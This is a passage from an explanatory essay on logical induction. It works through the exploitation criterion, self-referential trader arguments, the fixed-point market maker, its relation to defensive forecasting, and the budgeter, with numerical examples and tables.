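| One share of "1+1=2" a day, at 50 cents until day 99 and 1 dollar from day 100 | −49.50 dollars | +49.50 dollars | no |
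| One share of an undecidable sentence a day, always at 50 cents | no limit | no limit | no |
| One share of an undecidable sentence a day, at 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on | never below −1 dollar | no limit | yes |

The market in the second row was wrong for 99 days and then corrected itself. The definition allows this, and would even if the correction had taken a million years, because the trader's gains stop at a fixed sum.

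The last row is stranger because the trader never receives any money from its shares. It spends less than a dollar in total and collects ever more shares in a sentence that no proof will settle. Its net worth grows without limit in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, and the definition only requires high values in some plausible worlds. The market offers ever longer odds against a sentence that can't be disproved as it lowers the price towards zero. The definition counts this as an error even though the market loses no cash.

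### Why the definition uses every plausible world

If we valued shares by what is actually true, no program could check every trader's finances, and a trader could look safe because of luck. It might borrow millions to buy shares in an open conjecture, for example, and its net worth would never fall if the conjecture happened to be true. When we also count the worlds where the conjecture is false, the trader is deeply in debt until someone finds a proof.

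Counting only cash from settled shares would be simpler too, but it would miss arbitrage between sentences that never settle. In the earlier example, arithmetic proved "A or B" without proving either sentence, and 10 shares of each cost 5 dollars in total but turned out to be worth at least 10. Suppose the prices stay the same, the trader buys this portfolio every day, and the proof of "A or B" appears on day 100. The trader's net worth may be as low as minus 495 dollars on day 99, but it is at least plus 500 dollars on day 100 and rises by at least 5 dollars every day after that. The trader exploits the market even though it never buys a share in a provable sentence and so never receives a payout.

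The lower limit also matters when a trader makes a profit every time. Suppose the price of an unsettled sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a trader that buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. At these prices, it earns 2 dollars, 20 dollars and 200 dollars. But while it holds the third batch, it has spent 400 dollars and has only 22 dollars of earlier profit, so its net worth is minus 378 dollars in a world where the sentence is false. With the fourth batch, the figure is minus 3,778 dollars. Its plausible losses have no limit, so it doesn't exploit the market. If it never held more than one share, it would earn 20 cents per swing and its net worth would never fall below minus 40 cents, so it would exploit the market.

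Some traders need to wait for earlier shares to settle before buying more, as well as keep their stakes small. Suppose that a new theorem goes on sale each day at 50 cents, the theorem from day n reaches the list of proofs only on day 2ⁿ, and a trader buys one share of every theorem. By day 1,000, nine of its shares have settled and 991 are still open. If nothing on the list bears on the open ones, they are all worthless in some plausible world, where the trader's net worth is minus 491 dollars. This figure keeps falling forever, even though every share will eventually be worth a dollar.

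A patient trader buys one share at a time and waits for the proof before it buys another. It buys on days 1, 2, 4 and 16, and the last of these shares settles on day 65,536. By then it has earned 2 dollars, and the next share it buys won't settle until day 2 to the power 65,536. The trader still exploits the market because it never risks more than 50 cents, its winnings have no upper limit, and the definition sets no deadline for earning them.

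### The criterion

A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. This requirement is called the logical induction criterion. A trader is efficiently computable if some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 7, limits the number of steps its program takes to write the order for day n.

The criterion requires a ceiling on the winnings of every fast trader whose losses are limited, but no single ceiling has to cover all of these traders. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties of good reasoning about unproved claims. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, and the other ten follow. The two are that a program can compute the prices and that no efficient strategy can exploit them.

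The time limit applies only to writing the formulas. A trader's formulas receive today's prices without using any of that time, however long the market took to compute them. The trader can't compute those prices itself within the time limit, and the criterion depends on this.

### No market withstands every computable trader

If we dropped the time limit on traders, we could write, for each computable market, a computable trader that exploits it, provided that the deductive process eventually lists every theorem of Peano arithmetic and that arithmetic is consistent. The trader would bet on sentences that refer to their own prices.

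Call the sentence for day n Sₙ. It is true exactly when the market's price for Sₙ on day n is below 50 cents. On each day n, the trader does the following:

1. If it has an open bet, it checks whether that sentence or its negation is on today's list of proofs. If neither is there, it orders nothing today.
2. Otherwise, it runs the market's own program to find the price p of Sₙ on day n.
3. If p is below 0.5, it orders one share of Sₙ. If p is 0.5 or more, it sells one share.

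The order is always a constant, either 1 or −1, and the format allows this because a constant is a continuous formula. Continuity restricts how an order may depend on the prices the market supplies, but this trader has already computed the price and chosen its order inside its own program, which can use any instruction.

The trader gains at least 50 cents on every bet. If p is below 0.5, then Sₙ is true, and the trader has paid less than 50 cents for something worth a dollar. If p is 0.5 or more, then Sₙ is false, and the trader has sold something worthless for at least 50 cents.

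Every bet also settles, because the market's program stops with a definite price for Sₙ on day n, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any calculation that stops. Peano arithmetic therefore proves either Sₙ or its negation, and whichever it proves eventually appears on the list. The trader then bets again, so it wins infinitely often.

While a bet is open, the trader may be wrong in some plausible worlds. In those worlds it loses p if it bought, which is less than 50 cents, or 1 − p if it sold, which is at most 50 cents. It never has more than one open bet, so after k settled bets its net worth is at least 0.50 × k − 0.50 dollars. Its net worth never falls below minus 50 cents and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

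The argument produces a different trader to beat each market, not one that beats them all, because each trader has to contain a copy of its market's program.

The same argument shows that no logical inductor for arithmetic can compute its prices in polynomial time, so it must be slower than every trader it has to withstand. Suppose a market could compute the price of Sₙ on day n in polynomial time. Then the trader's second step would be fast enough. The first step might still be slow, because the deductive process may take a long time to produce its lists. But the trader can spend a limited number of steps each day checking old lists, a device that Garrabrant and colleagues use in one of their proofs. It would then notice settlements late and bet less often, but its winnings would still have no limit, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

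### Choosing the class of traders

Traders are restricted to polynomial time partly for convenience. The 2017 paper calls the restriction "not crucial to the definition", and the 2016 paper explains that polynomial time has useful closure properties. A trader that needs n² steps on day n will need about n³/3 if it also repeats all its earlier calculations. That is still polynomial, but it would break a limit of n² steps. Many of the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs refer to their own past orders, so allowing this makes the proofs easier.

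The boundary depends only on how the number of steps grows in the long run, so it isn't a good guide to which programs are fast in practice. A trader that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n qualifies and one that needs 1.001ⁿ steps does not, although the second is faster from day 2 until about day 1.4 million.

With a smaller class, such as traders limited to n² steps, the market can run faster, but its prices may reflect fewer patterns. If a pattern among sentences takes n³ steps to detect, perhaps no trader in the class can profit from it, and then the criterion would allow the market to misprice those sentences forever. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as a "dumber" inductor with a better running time. With a larger class, such as traders limited to 2ⁿ steps, the prices must reflect more patterns and take longer to compute.

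The construction by Garrabrant and colleagues works for any class of traders that a program can list. A program can list traders with a time limit because it can stop any trader that runs over the limit and treat its order as empty. Without a limit, the program can't tell in general whether a candidate will ever finish writing its order. By the argument above, no other way of listing traders could solve this problem for all computable traders at once. Among the classes that can be listed, the choice depends on how much computing time one is willing to use to get better prices. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how a market's running time relates to how quickly its prices settle.

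### Traders and markets that counter each other

The same contest arises in an ordinary asset market, where no proof determines a payout and a trader profits only from price changes. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, considers traders that choose how many shares to hold before they see the next price. For any such trader whose program always returns an exact number, he constructs a computable sequence of prices on which every holding loses money. The price falls by a fixed percentage whenever the trader owns shares, and rises by the same percentage whenever the trader has sold shares it doesn't own.

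In Svozil's example, the price moves by 10 percent at each step, and the trader holds one share, then owes one share, then holds nothing. The price starts at 100 and moves to 90, 99 and 108.9. The trader loses 10 on the first move and 9 on the second, and gains nothing on the third. No one has to watch the trader's orders for this to work, because anyone with the trader's program can calculate the whole sequence in advance.

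Svozil also proves a converse. If a computable program generates the prices and they change at every step, some computable trader profits at every step. The trader runs the price program to see whether the next move is up or down, then buys or sells accordingly. Svozil presents these proofs as restatements of known ideas, and defeating a predictor by doing the opposite of what it predicts is an old method. His paper explains how both results can be true.

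For every trader there is a market that defeats it, and for every market with changing prices there is a trader that defeats it. These claims don't conflict, because each is about a response to an opponent that is already fixed. A trader and a market can't defeat each other, because the trader's position would have to both match and oppose the direction of the next price move. If each program tries to simulate the other before it acts, neither ever finishes.

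A logical inductor avoids this endless simulation by treating the two sides unequally. The traders submit their formulas before the market sets the day's prices, which puts the market in the position of Svozil's countermarket. The trader that bets on the sentences Sₙ reverses these positions by computing the market's response in advance. A trader limited to polynomial time can't do this because it doesn't have enough time to run the market's program, although the market has enough time to run the traders' programs.

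Svozil warns that a player responding to an opponent doesn't always need more computing power than the opponent. If a price always rises, a trader can beat it by always owning shares, which takes no computation. A logical inductor needs more time than its traders because it faces all of them at once, and if it ran in polynomial time, one of them would simulate it.

The closest parallel to exploitation in Svozil's paper is a trader with limited credit, who may not lose more than a fixed sum C on any possible price history and succeeds if its gains grow without limit. If a fair coin decides each price move, the chance that the trader's gains reach K by a given date is at most C/(C + K). With 1 dollar of credit, the chance of gaining 99 dollars is at most 1 percent. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce unlimited gains from limited credit, which helps explain why such gains are evidence of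 a real flaw in the prices.

When the price moves follow a computable rule, a trader that knows the rule can stake everything on each move and double its money every time, turning one dollar into 1,024 after ten moves. So if every computable trader with limited credit has limited gains on a sequence of ups and downs, the sequence can't be computable. Mathematicians call such sequences computably random. Logical inductors face a similar obstacle if they have to withstand every computable trader, but a computable market can withstand every polynomial-time trader.

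## Setting each day's prices

Traders submit their formulas before the day's prices exist, and a routine called the market maker uses the formulas to set the prices. The market maker takes one trader's order. The full construction has many traders, so Garrabrant and colleagues first add their formulas together into a single order. For any trader, the market maker finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true.

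The market maker receives the day number, the order and all earlier prices. The earlier prices are fixed, so only today's prices are unknown in the order's formulas. It then sets a price for each sentence the trader may buy or sell. Every other sentence keeps the default price of 0, and the trader can't gain from this because it doesn't trade those sentences. *Market Logic I* describes a similar market, in which the market maker can perfectly predict the same day's combined orders but can't look further ahead.

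### Prices that stay put

A simple way to look for good prices is to start anywhere, raise the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lower the price of whatever it wants to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues use this rule for each sentence:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered at the old prices)).

If a sentence costs 40 cents and the trader orders a quarter of a share at that price, the new price is 65 cents. If the trader orders 3 shares, the sum is 3.40, and the rule cuts it to 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit. But the market uses the rule only to find prices that the rule leaves unchanged, which mathematicians call a fixed point. It never has to follow the rule from day to day.

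Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. When there is only one sentence to price, the rule turns every price between 0 and 1 into another price between 0 and 1, so it can't lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so the size of the move changes without jumps, and there must be some price that the rule leaves unchanged. Brouwer proved that the same holds for any finite number of prices at once, as long as the rule is continuous and keeps every price between 0 and 1.

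The theorem is also a standard tool in game theory for proving that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that starts from a statement about finite grids. On each grid, a counting argument shows that some small cell approximates a fixed point. As the grids get finer, these cells converge to an exact fixed point.

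At a fixed point, there are three cases for each sentence:

- If the trader orders nothing, it neither gains nor loses on that sentence.
- If it buys, the price must be 1, because at any lower price the rule would have raised it. The trader pays a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar.
- If it sells, the price must be 0, because at any higher price the rule would have lowered it. The trader receives nothing and may owe a dollar per share.

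Let p be the price of a sentence, x the number of shares the trader orders, and v the value of a share, which is 1 or 0. The trader's gain on the sentence is x(v − p). When x is positive, p is 1, so v − p is at most 0. When x is negative, p is 0, so v − p is at least 0. The gain on each sentence is therefore never positive, and neither is the total gain over all the sentences in the order.

If the only trader orders one share at every price, the rule adds 1 to any price and caps the result at 1, so the only fixed point is a price of 1. The trader breaks even if the sentence is true and loses a dollar if it is false. The market maker uses no evidence about the sentence. It sets the price at 1 only because the trader would buy at any price.

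### Two traders and one price

Suppose one trader orders 3(0.8 − p) shares of a sentence and another orders 1(0.4 − p). The first buys whenever the price is below 80 cents and the second whenever it is below 40 cents. Their combined order is

3(0.8 − p) + 1(0.4 − p) = 2.8 − 4p,

which is zero at p = 0.7. This is the only fixed point. At 70 cents, the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3 shares.

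The combined order is zero, but both traders have made a bet. The first has paid the second 21 cents. If the sentence is true, the first trader makes a net gain of 9 cents at the second's expense, and if it is false, the second keeps the 21 cents. At a price like this, one trader's winnings come entirely from another.

The price is closer to 80 cents than to 40 because the first trader's order reacts three times as strongly to the price. When each trader's order has the form s(v − p), where v is the price at which it stops trading and s is the strength of its reaction, the clearing price is

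p = (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₖvₖ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ).

The next table keeps the second trader's order at 1(0.4 − p) and changes the strength of the first.

| First trader's order | Price | Shares the first trader buys from the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1(0.8 − p) | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 3(0.8 − p) | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 6(0.8 − p) | 0.743 | 0.343 |
| 30(0.8 − p) | 0.787 | 0.387 |

The price in the market of Kelly bettors was a similar average, but weighted by wealth. The market maker keeps no record of traders' wealth. A trader that has won a fortune and still orders 3(0.8 − p) has the same influence as on its first day, and a bad trader with large orders moves the price as much as a good one with equally large orders. For good traders to come to determine the price, something other than the market maker has to connect the size of a trader's orders to its past results.

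### A trader that ties two prices together

The previous section described a trader that buys the cheaper of two equivalent sentences. If A has price a and "not not A" has price b, the trader orders (b − a) shares of A and (a − b) shares of "not not A". Under the market maker's rule, the new price of A is a + (b − a) = b, and the new price of "not not A" is b + (a − b) = a. The rule swaps the two prices, so it leaves them unchanged exactly when they are equal. Every common price from 0 to 1 is therefore a fixed point, which means this trader forces the prices to be equal without determining their level.

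A second trader can determine how high the two prices are. Suppose it orders (0.6 − a) shares of A and never trades "not not A". The combined order is then zero only when both prices are 60 cents. The second trader's order for A sets the price of both sentences, because the first trader would profit from any gap. At 60 cents, neither trader buys or sells. A trader can therefore affect prices for years without making a trade, because prices depend on the orders it would have placed at other prices.

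The market maker calculates prices without using the list of proved sentences or the rules of propositional logic. Its guarantee covers every assignment of true and false, including absurd ones in which A is true and "not not A" is false. If a trader submitted the same pair of formulas for Goldbach's conjecture and a claim about a digit of pi, and nobody else traded, the market maker would set those two prices equal as well. Any mathematical information in the prices has to come from the traders' formulas.

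### Finding the prices by search

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it. Applying the rule repeatedly may not work. With the two traders above, the rule moves the price from 0.5 to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, and it never reaches the fixed point at 0.7.

The fixed point may also be a number that no program can write down as a fraction. If a trader orders 0.5 − p² shares, the only fixed point is the square root of one half, about 0.7071, whose decimals never end or repeat. The prices in the 2016 construction are always fractions, so the market maker settles for prices near a fixed point. On day n, it accepts any prices at which the trader's gain is at most

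2⁻ⁿ dollars

in every world. The allowance is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3, and so on. All these amounts together come to less than 1 dollar, however many days pass. A trader that faces this market maker alone can therefore never have a net worth above 1 dollar in any world, so it can't exploit the market. Because the limit applies in every world, it holds whichever sentences the deductive process releases and in whatever order.

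Suitable fractions always exist. The trader's largest possible gain changes continuously with the prices and is zero or less at the fixed point, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at all prices close enough to the fixed point. Some of those prices are fractions, because there are fractions as close as we like to any number.

The market maker finds them by brute force, in four steps:

1. It lists the sentences that appear in the order. Suppose there are k of them.
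2. It takes the next candidate from a list of all possible combinations of fractions for those k prices.
3. It puts the candidate prices into the formulas, which gives a definite number of shares for each sentence. It then works out the trader's gain for each of the 2ᵏ ways of making the k sentences true or false.
4. If the largest gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ, it announces these prices. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

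There are infinitely many worlds, but two worlds that agree on the k sentences give the same gain, so the check in step 3 is finite. The search always ends because the list contains an acceptable candidate.

Suppose the search is run on the two traders who clear at 70 cents, and the list starts with the fractions that have the smallest denominators: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4. At a price of 1/2, the combined order is for 0.8 shares, which would gain 40 cents if the sentence is true. That is within the allowance on day 1, so the price is 50 cents. On day 2 the allowance is only 25 cents, so if the traders submit the same orders, the search continues to 2/3, where the largest gain is about 4.4 cents. That is within the allowance through day 4. From day 5 the allowance is about 3 cents or less, and the first fraction to pass is 7/10, the exact clearing price.

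The allowance matters most in the early days and for small orders. A trader that always orders one share can force the price to at least 50 cents on day 1 and at least 99.9 cents on day 10. But if it orders only half a share on day 1, every price is acceptable, because half a share can't gain more than 50 cents. The list above begins with 0, so the market maker would give the sentence a price of 0 even though the only trader is buying it.

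The market maker is stricter than necessary with the trader who trades A against "not not A". If the two prices differ by d, the trader gains d² in every plausible world. If the market maker checked only those worlds, its allowance of 2⁻¹⁰ on day 10 would permit a gap of about 3 cents. But it also checks the world in which the cheaper sentence is true and the other is false. The trader gains d + d² in that world, so the gap can be no more than about a tenth of a cent.

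### Running it on a computer

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a public implementation of the whole algorithm, written for simplicity rather than speed. With each update, the user supplies a sentence to treat as true and one new trader. The package shows how the market works for the traders it receives, but because it doesn't list every possible fast trader, the guarantee against all of them doesn't carry over.

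The package comes with an example that makes two updates and prints prices for up to three sentences. After the first update, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0. The second sentence follows from the first, so its price should never be lower. After the second update, the prices are 0 and 1 respectively, which is at least possible. One would expect early prices like the first pair from a market maker that does no logic, although the printed output doesn't show which trader's order produced them.

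This kind of search would be hard to extend much further. With prices in whole cents, three sentences have 101³ combinations, or about a million, and each combination needs a check of 8 cases. Ten sentences have about 10²⁰ combinations, each with 1,024 cases to check. The search can stop early if it happens to find suitable prices, but later days also require finer fractions than whole cents. The example shows that a program can carry out the procedure on a few sentences, but it isn't evidence of how good the prices become after many days.

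### Defensive forecasting

Statisticians had used much the same argument a decade earlier to make forecasts. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game with three players. In each round, a gambler called Skeptic announces a continuous formula for the number of shares to buy at each possible forecast. Forecaster then announces a probability, and Reality reveals whether the event happened. If the forecast was p, Skeptic's capital changes by

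(number of shares ordered at p) × (outcome − p),

with an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Forecaster can always keep Skeptic's capital from growing. If Skeptic's formula is zero at some forecast, Forecaster announces that forecast. If it is never zero, then because it is continuous, it is either always positive, and Forecaster announces 1, or always negative, and Forecaster announces 0. All three choices are fixed points of the market maker's rule for a single price.

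Vovk and colleagues wanted to turn the laws of probability into forecasting methods. Under the law of large numbers, for instance, the average forecast should match the frequency of the event over many rounds. Suppose we can write a betting strategy that makes a bettor rich whenever the forecasts break this law. If Forecaster plays defensively against that strategy, the bettor can't get rich, so the forecasts must obey the law. This works without any assumptions about the data, even if Reality tries to make the forecasts fail.

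How useful the forecasts are depends on Skeptic's strategy. If Skeptic tests only whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, Forecaster can pass using only forecasts of 0 and 1. It forecasts 1 whenever the event has so far happened more often than the forecasts implied, and 0 whenever it has happened less often. The errors then never add up to more than 1 in either direction, so the average error approaches zero. For a fair coin, though, the forecasts would keep switching between certainty of heads and certainty of tails, which would be useless to anyone who had to act on them.

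A better strategy tests calibration near each possible forecast. In the version that Vovk and colleagues call K29, Skeptic looks at the earlier rounds and orders

the sum over past rounds of K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where p is the forecast under consideration, pᵢ a past forecast and yᵢ the outcome that followed it. The weight K(p, pᵢ) is 1 when the two forecasts are equal and falls quickly as they move apart. In the experiment by Vovk and colleagues, a past forecast 5 percentage points away counted for only about 0.2 percent as much as an identical one. Skeptic therefore buys at 70 percent if events with forecasts near 70 percent have happened more often than that.

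They ran this method, K29, on 1,000 simulated coin tosses. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then takes the frequency of successes. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but stalled around 50 percent before continuing towards 1. A single forecast is easy to find because a program can keep halving the interval that contains it, and ten halvings were enough in this experiment. A market maker that has to set many prices at once can't find them this way.

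### What a defensive forecaster cannot avoid

Philip Dawid long ago objected that no forecasting method can be calibrated on all possible data. For any method, the data can be such that each event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50 percent. Forecasts below 50 percent are then always too low, and the others are always too high. In the logical inductor, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents has the same effect.

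Vovk and colleagues reply that their forecasts approach 50 percent in this situation. A continuous test can't separate forecasts just below 50 percent from those just above, so it never detects the error, and neither would an observer who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places. This is a fair reply, but it makes calibration weaker than the everyday meaning suggests. Forecasts can count as calibrated even when their errors follow a regular pattern, as long as the pattern is too fine for any permitted gambler to use.

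Forecaster can also randomise, provided Reality has to choose the outcome without seeing the final draw. Suppose a gambler buys below 50 percent and sells otherwise. If Forecaster announces either 49.9 or 50 percent with equal probability, the gambler buys half the time and sells half the time, and gains almost nothing on average. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk 2007) shows that this method follows from the continuous one, by smoothing the gambler's discontinuous order over nearby forecasts until it becomes continuous. For a yes-or-no event, Forecaster never needs to randomise between more than two forecasts.

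### How the market maker differs

The 2005 game asks for one probability at a time, so Forecaster can find it without Brouwer's theorem. Other versions are closer to the market maker. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, forecasts can have many components, and Skeptic's order assigns a direction and a size to every possible forecast. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Takemura with a 2004 version that covers very general kinds of outcomes, and traces the idea to an earlier lemma by Levin about tests of randomness. In their survey of related work, Garrabrant and colleagues name the Kelly market of Beygelzimer and colleagues as a close relative. They leave out defensive forecasting, although the market maker's proof is closer to it.

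The two methods also differ in when outcomes are known. Forecaster learns the outcome after every round, and K29 needs those outcomes to calculate the next order. Some logical sentences will never be proved or disproved, so the market maker has to limit its losses under every possible answer on the day of the trade. Its prices must also be rational numbers, which is why its trader can gain a little each day while Skeptic in the idealised game gains nothing.

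The two approaches differ most in their choice of gambler. Vovk and colleagues design a particular Skeptic for a particular law, such as calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues want prices that no fast trader can exploit, whatever law it tests, so they must combine all those traders into one.

*Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, by Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, also deals with combining many opinions. A forecaster hears from a list of experts and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them. The usual solution, the Aggregating Algorithm, weights each expert by past performance. For log loss, its forecast is the weighted average from the market of Kelly bettors. Chernov and colleagues found that defensive forecasting gives the same guarantees and even the same predictions in the standard setting, where the number of possible outcomes is finite. This gives some support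 to the popular picture of a logical inductor, because here a search for prices that defeat a combined gambler does lead to following the experts with the best record.

However, that result depends on how the gambler is built. To test for forecasts that are too high or too low, Vovk and colleagues divide Skeptic's starting capital of 1 dollar between two accounts. Skeptic uses one to bet that the event will happen and the other to bet that it won't. Each bet is a fixed fraction of the money left in its account, so the bets shrink as an account loses, and its balance never falls below zero. Forecaster keeps the total at 1 dollar or less. Since neither account can be negative, neither can ever hold more than 1 dollar.

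The two traders who clear at 70 cents have no such safeguard. Suppose they submit the same orders every day for a new sentence, the market maker sets the price at exactly 70 cents, and each sentence is proved the next day. The first trader gains 9 cents a day, and the second loses the same amount. After 1,000 days, the first is ahead by 90 dollars, but their combined gain is still zero. The first trader never risks more than 21 cents and its winnings have no upper limit, so it exploits the market even though the combined trader does not.

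## Giving each trader a budget

The trader that loses 9 cents a day can keep paying the other one forever, because the market maker never checks what a trader can afford. A second routine, the budgeter, takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and rewrites the trader's orders so that they can never lose more than b in any plausible world. The market maker then sets prices for the rewritten orders.

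Proofs enter the construction at this step. Unlike the market maker, the budgeter uses the list of proved sentences every day, because it checks only worlds that are still plausible.

### How the budgeter shrinks an order

On day n, the budgeter works out two amounts for each plausible world:

- M, the money the trader has left in that world, which is b plus its net worth there from all earlier trades;
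- L, the loss that today's order would make in that world.

If L is no larger than M, the trader can afford the order in that world. If L is larger, the order has to shrink to the fraction M/L. Garrabrant and colleagues combine the two cases in one expression and take its lowest value:

factor = the smallest value of 1 / max(1, L/M) over all plausible worlds.

The budgeter then multiplies every number of shares in the order by this factor.

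*Logical inductor construction*, by IssaRice, illustrates the choice of the smallest value with a trader who has 10 dollars. Alice predicts that today's order will lose 30 dollars, and Bob predicts 50. One of them is right, but the trader doesn't know which. If it cuts the order to a fifth of its size, it loses 6 dollars if Alice is right and 10 if Bob is, so it can pay in both cases. The budgeter's formula also allows the trader's money to differ between worlds. If the trader had 10 dollars in Alice's world and 25 in Bob's, it could afford a third of the order in Alice's world and half in Bob's, so the limit would be a third.

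M depends only on past trades, so it is a fixed number by the time the budgeter runs. L depends on today's prices, which haven't been set yet. The factor is therefore a formula in today's prices, and it can be written with the operations traders are allowed to use. The rewritten order is still continuous, so the market maker can treat it like any other order and find the price and the size of the cut in the same calculation.

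A program can in principle account for every world, because if the trader has traded in k sentences, only the 2ᵏ combinations of true and false for those sentences matter, and the program can check which of them fit the list. But the rewritten formula may need a term for each combination, so it can have 1,024 terms for a trader with ten sentences.

### The rule that stops a trader for good

The fraction M/L makes sense only if M is positive. Each day, the budgeter therefore first checks all earlier days. If the trader's net worth on any of those days was minus b or lower in a world that was plausible on that day, the budgeter replaces the trader's order with zero today and on every later day. The check uses the trader's original orders, before any cuts, at the market's actual prices.

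The budgeter can cut a trader's orders at most once. It makes a cut only if L exceeds M in some plausible world. In that world, the original order would take the trader's net worth below minus b, which triggers the stop the next day. A budgeted trader therefore trades in full, perhaps forever. If it does stop, it places at most one reduced order first.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three properties of the budgeter:

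1. If the trader's plausible net worth has stayed above minus b on every day up to and including today, the budgeter leaves today's order alone. In that case L is below M in every plausible world, so the factor is 1, and the stop rule has had no reason to apply.
2. The budgeted trader's plausible net worth never falls below minus b. As long as the trader is active, the budgeter has cut none of its earlier orders, so M is the money it really has. The factor limits today's loss to M in each plausible world. Once the trader has stopped, its holdings no longer change, and new proofs can only remove worlds, which can't lower the worst valuation.
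3. If a trader exploits the market, its budgeted version also does so for some whole-number budget. A trader that exploits the market has a lower limit on its plausible net worth. Any budget that exceeds this limit leaves all its orders unchanged, by the first property.

### Five days with two traders

Two traders deal in a new claim each day, and each has a budget of 1 dollar. At price p, the first orders 5(0.9 − p) shares and the second orders 5(0.5 − p). Every claim turns out to be true, and its proof reaches the list overnight. Each trader enters once, with equal weight, and the market maker finds the exact clearing price.

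On the first three days, both traders can afford their orders, and the market clears when

5(0.9 − p) + 5(0.5 − p) = 0,

which gives a price of 70 cents. The first trader buys one share from the second, and when the proof arrives, the second has lost 30 cents. After three days it has 10 cents left.

On day 4, the second trader wants to sell 5(p − 0.5) shares. If the claim is true, it loses 1 − p on each of them, so with 10 cents it can afford to sell only 0.1/(1 − p) shares. The price has to make the first trader buy exactly this number:

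5(0.9 − p) = 0.1/(1 − p), or (0.9 − p)(1 − p) = 0.02.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 0.8. At 80 cents, the second trader wants to sell 1.5 shares. That would lose 30 cents if the claim is true, three times what the trader has, so the budgeter cuts the order to a third, and the first trader buys that half share.

| Day | Price | Shares the second trader wants to sell | Shares it sells | First trader's money after the proof | Second trader's money after the proof |
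|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The budgeter stops the second trader on day 5 because its original orders would have left it $1.20 down on day 4. Only the order 5(0.9 − p) remains, so the price is 90 cents. IssaRice wonders whether the stop rule ever triggers or is there only to keep the formula well defined. The rule triggers here because it checks the original orders, which can lose more than the budget even though the rewritten orders can't.

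The price then stays at 90 cents, although every claim so far has been true. The first trader has no competitor left, but it buys only below 90 cents. The price would move closer to a dollar only if another trader bought at 90 cents or more.

### Wealth is a ceiling on orders

In the first three days of the example, the first trader's money rises from $1 to $1.90, but the price doesn't move. The price moves on day 4, when the second trader can no longer pay for its orders. This differs from the popular picture, in which the better trader's growing wealth moves the price. Kelly bettors with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 would have raised the price to about 76 cents by day 2, because their bets grow and shrink with their wealth.

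The budgeter never enlarges an order, so a trader that always bets one share a day gains no influence by winning. Its winnings only make the budgeter less likely to cut its later orders.

A trader can use its winnings to influence the price more by placing larger orders. Suppose the first trader multiplies its order by the money it has. On day 2 it has 1.30 dollars, so it orders 6.5(0.9 − p) shares, and the market clears at about 72.6 cents instead of 70. The trader's own formula has to include this multiplication, because no other part of the construction does it.

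A trader's starting wealth is meant to express confidence in its way of judging claims. But a trader also has a way of sizing bets, and a commenter on Abram Demski's essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* worries that it is unclear what confidence in that would mean. The worry is fair for a market with a few traders. It matters less when every fast program may trade, because every good way of judging claims is then used by some traders that raise their stakes as they win.

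### Open bets count at their worst

Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar buys 4 shares of an undecidable sentence at 20 cents each. This leaves it with 20 cents in the worlds where the sentence is false. If the price later rises to 60 cents, the shares would sell for 2.40 dollars, but the trader still has only 20 cents in those worlds. It can therefore risk at most 20 cents on a new bet about an unrelated claim.

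The trader can free its budget by selling. If it sells the 4 shares at 60 cents, it makes a profit of 1.60 dollars whether the sentence is true or false, and then has 2.60 dollars in every plausible world. A rise in the price therefore adds to what a trader can safely stake only after the trader has sold its shares.

Demski prefers a different way of counting money, in which all traders must sell their holdings every morning at the new day's prices and buy back whatever they still want. A rise in price then counts as a gain at once, and a trader exploits the market if its total wealth has no upper limit over time. Demski reports a proof that this definition agrees with the 2016 one for the algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues and for a wider class of "reasonable" logical inductors. The proof is unpublished, so nobody else can yet check which markets belong to that class.

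He gives an intuitive reason why the two definitions should agree. A market that doesn't know the future can be sure of avoiding unlimited losses to a trader in reality only if it avoids them in every world. Where the definitions differ, he doubts that the stricter one from 2016 is better, because he is convinced only that a market should avoid unlimited losses in reality, not in some hypothetical world.

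### Spending money that may never arrive

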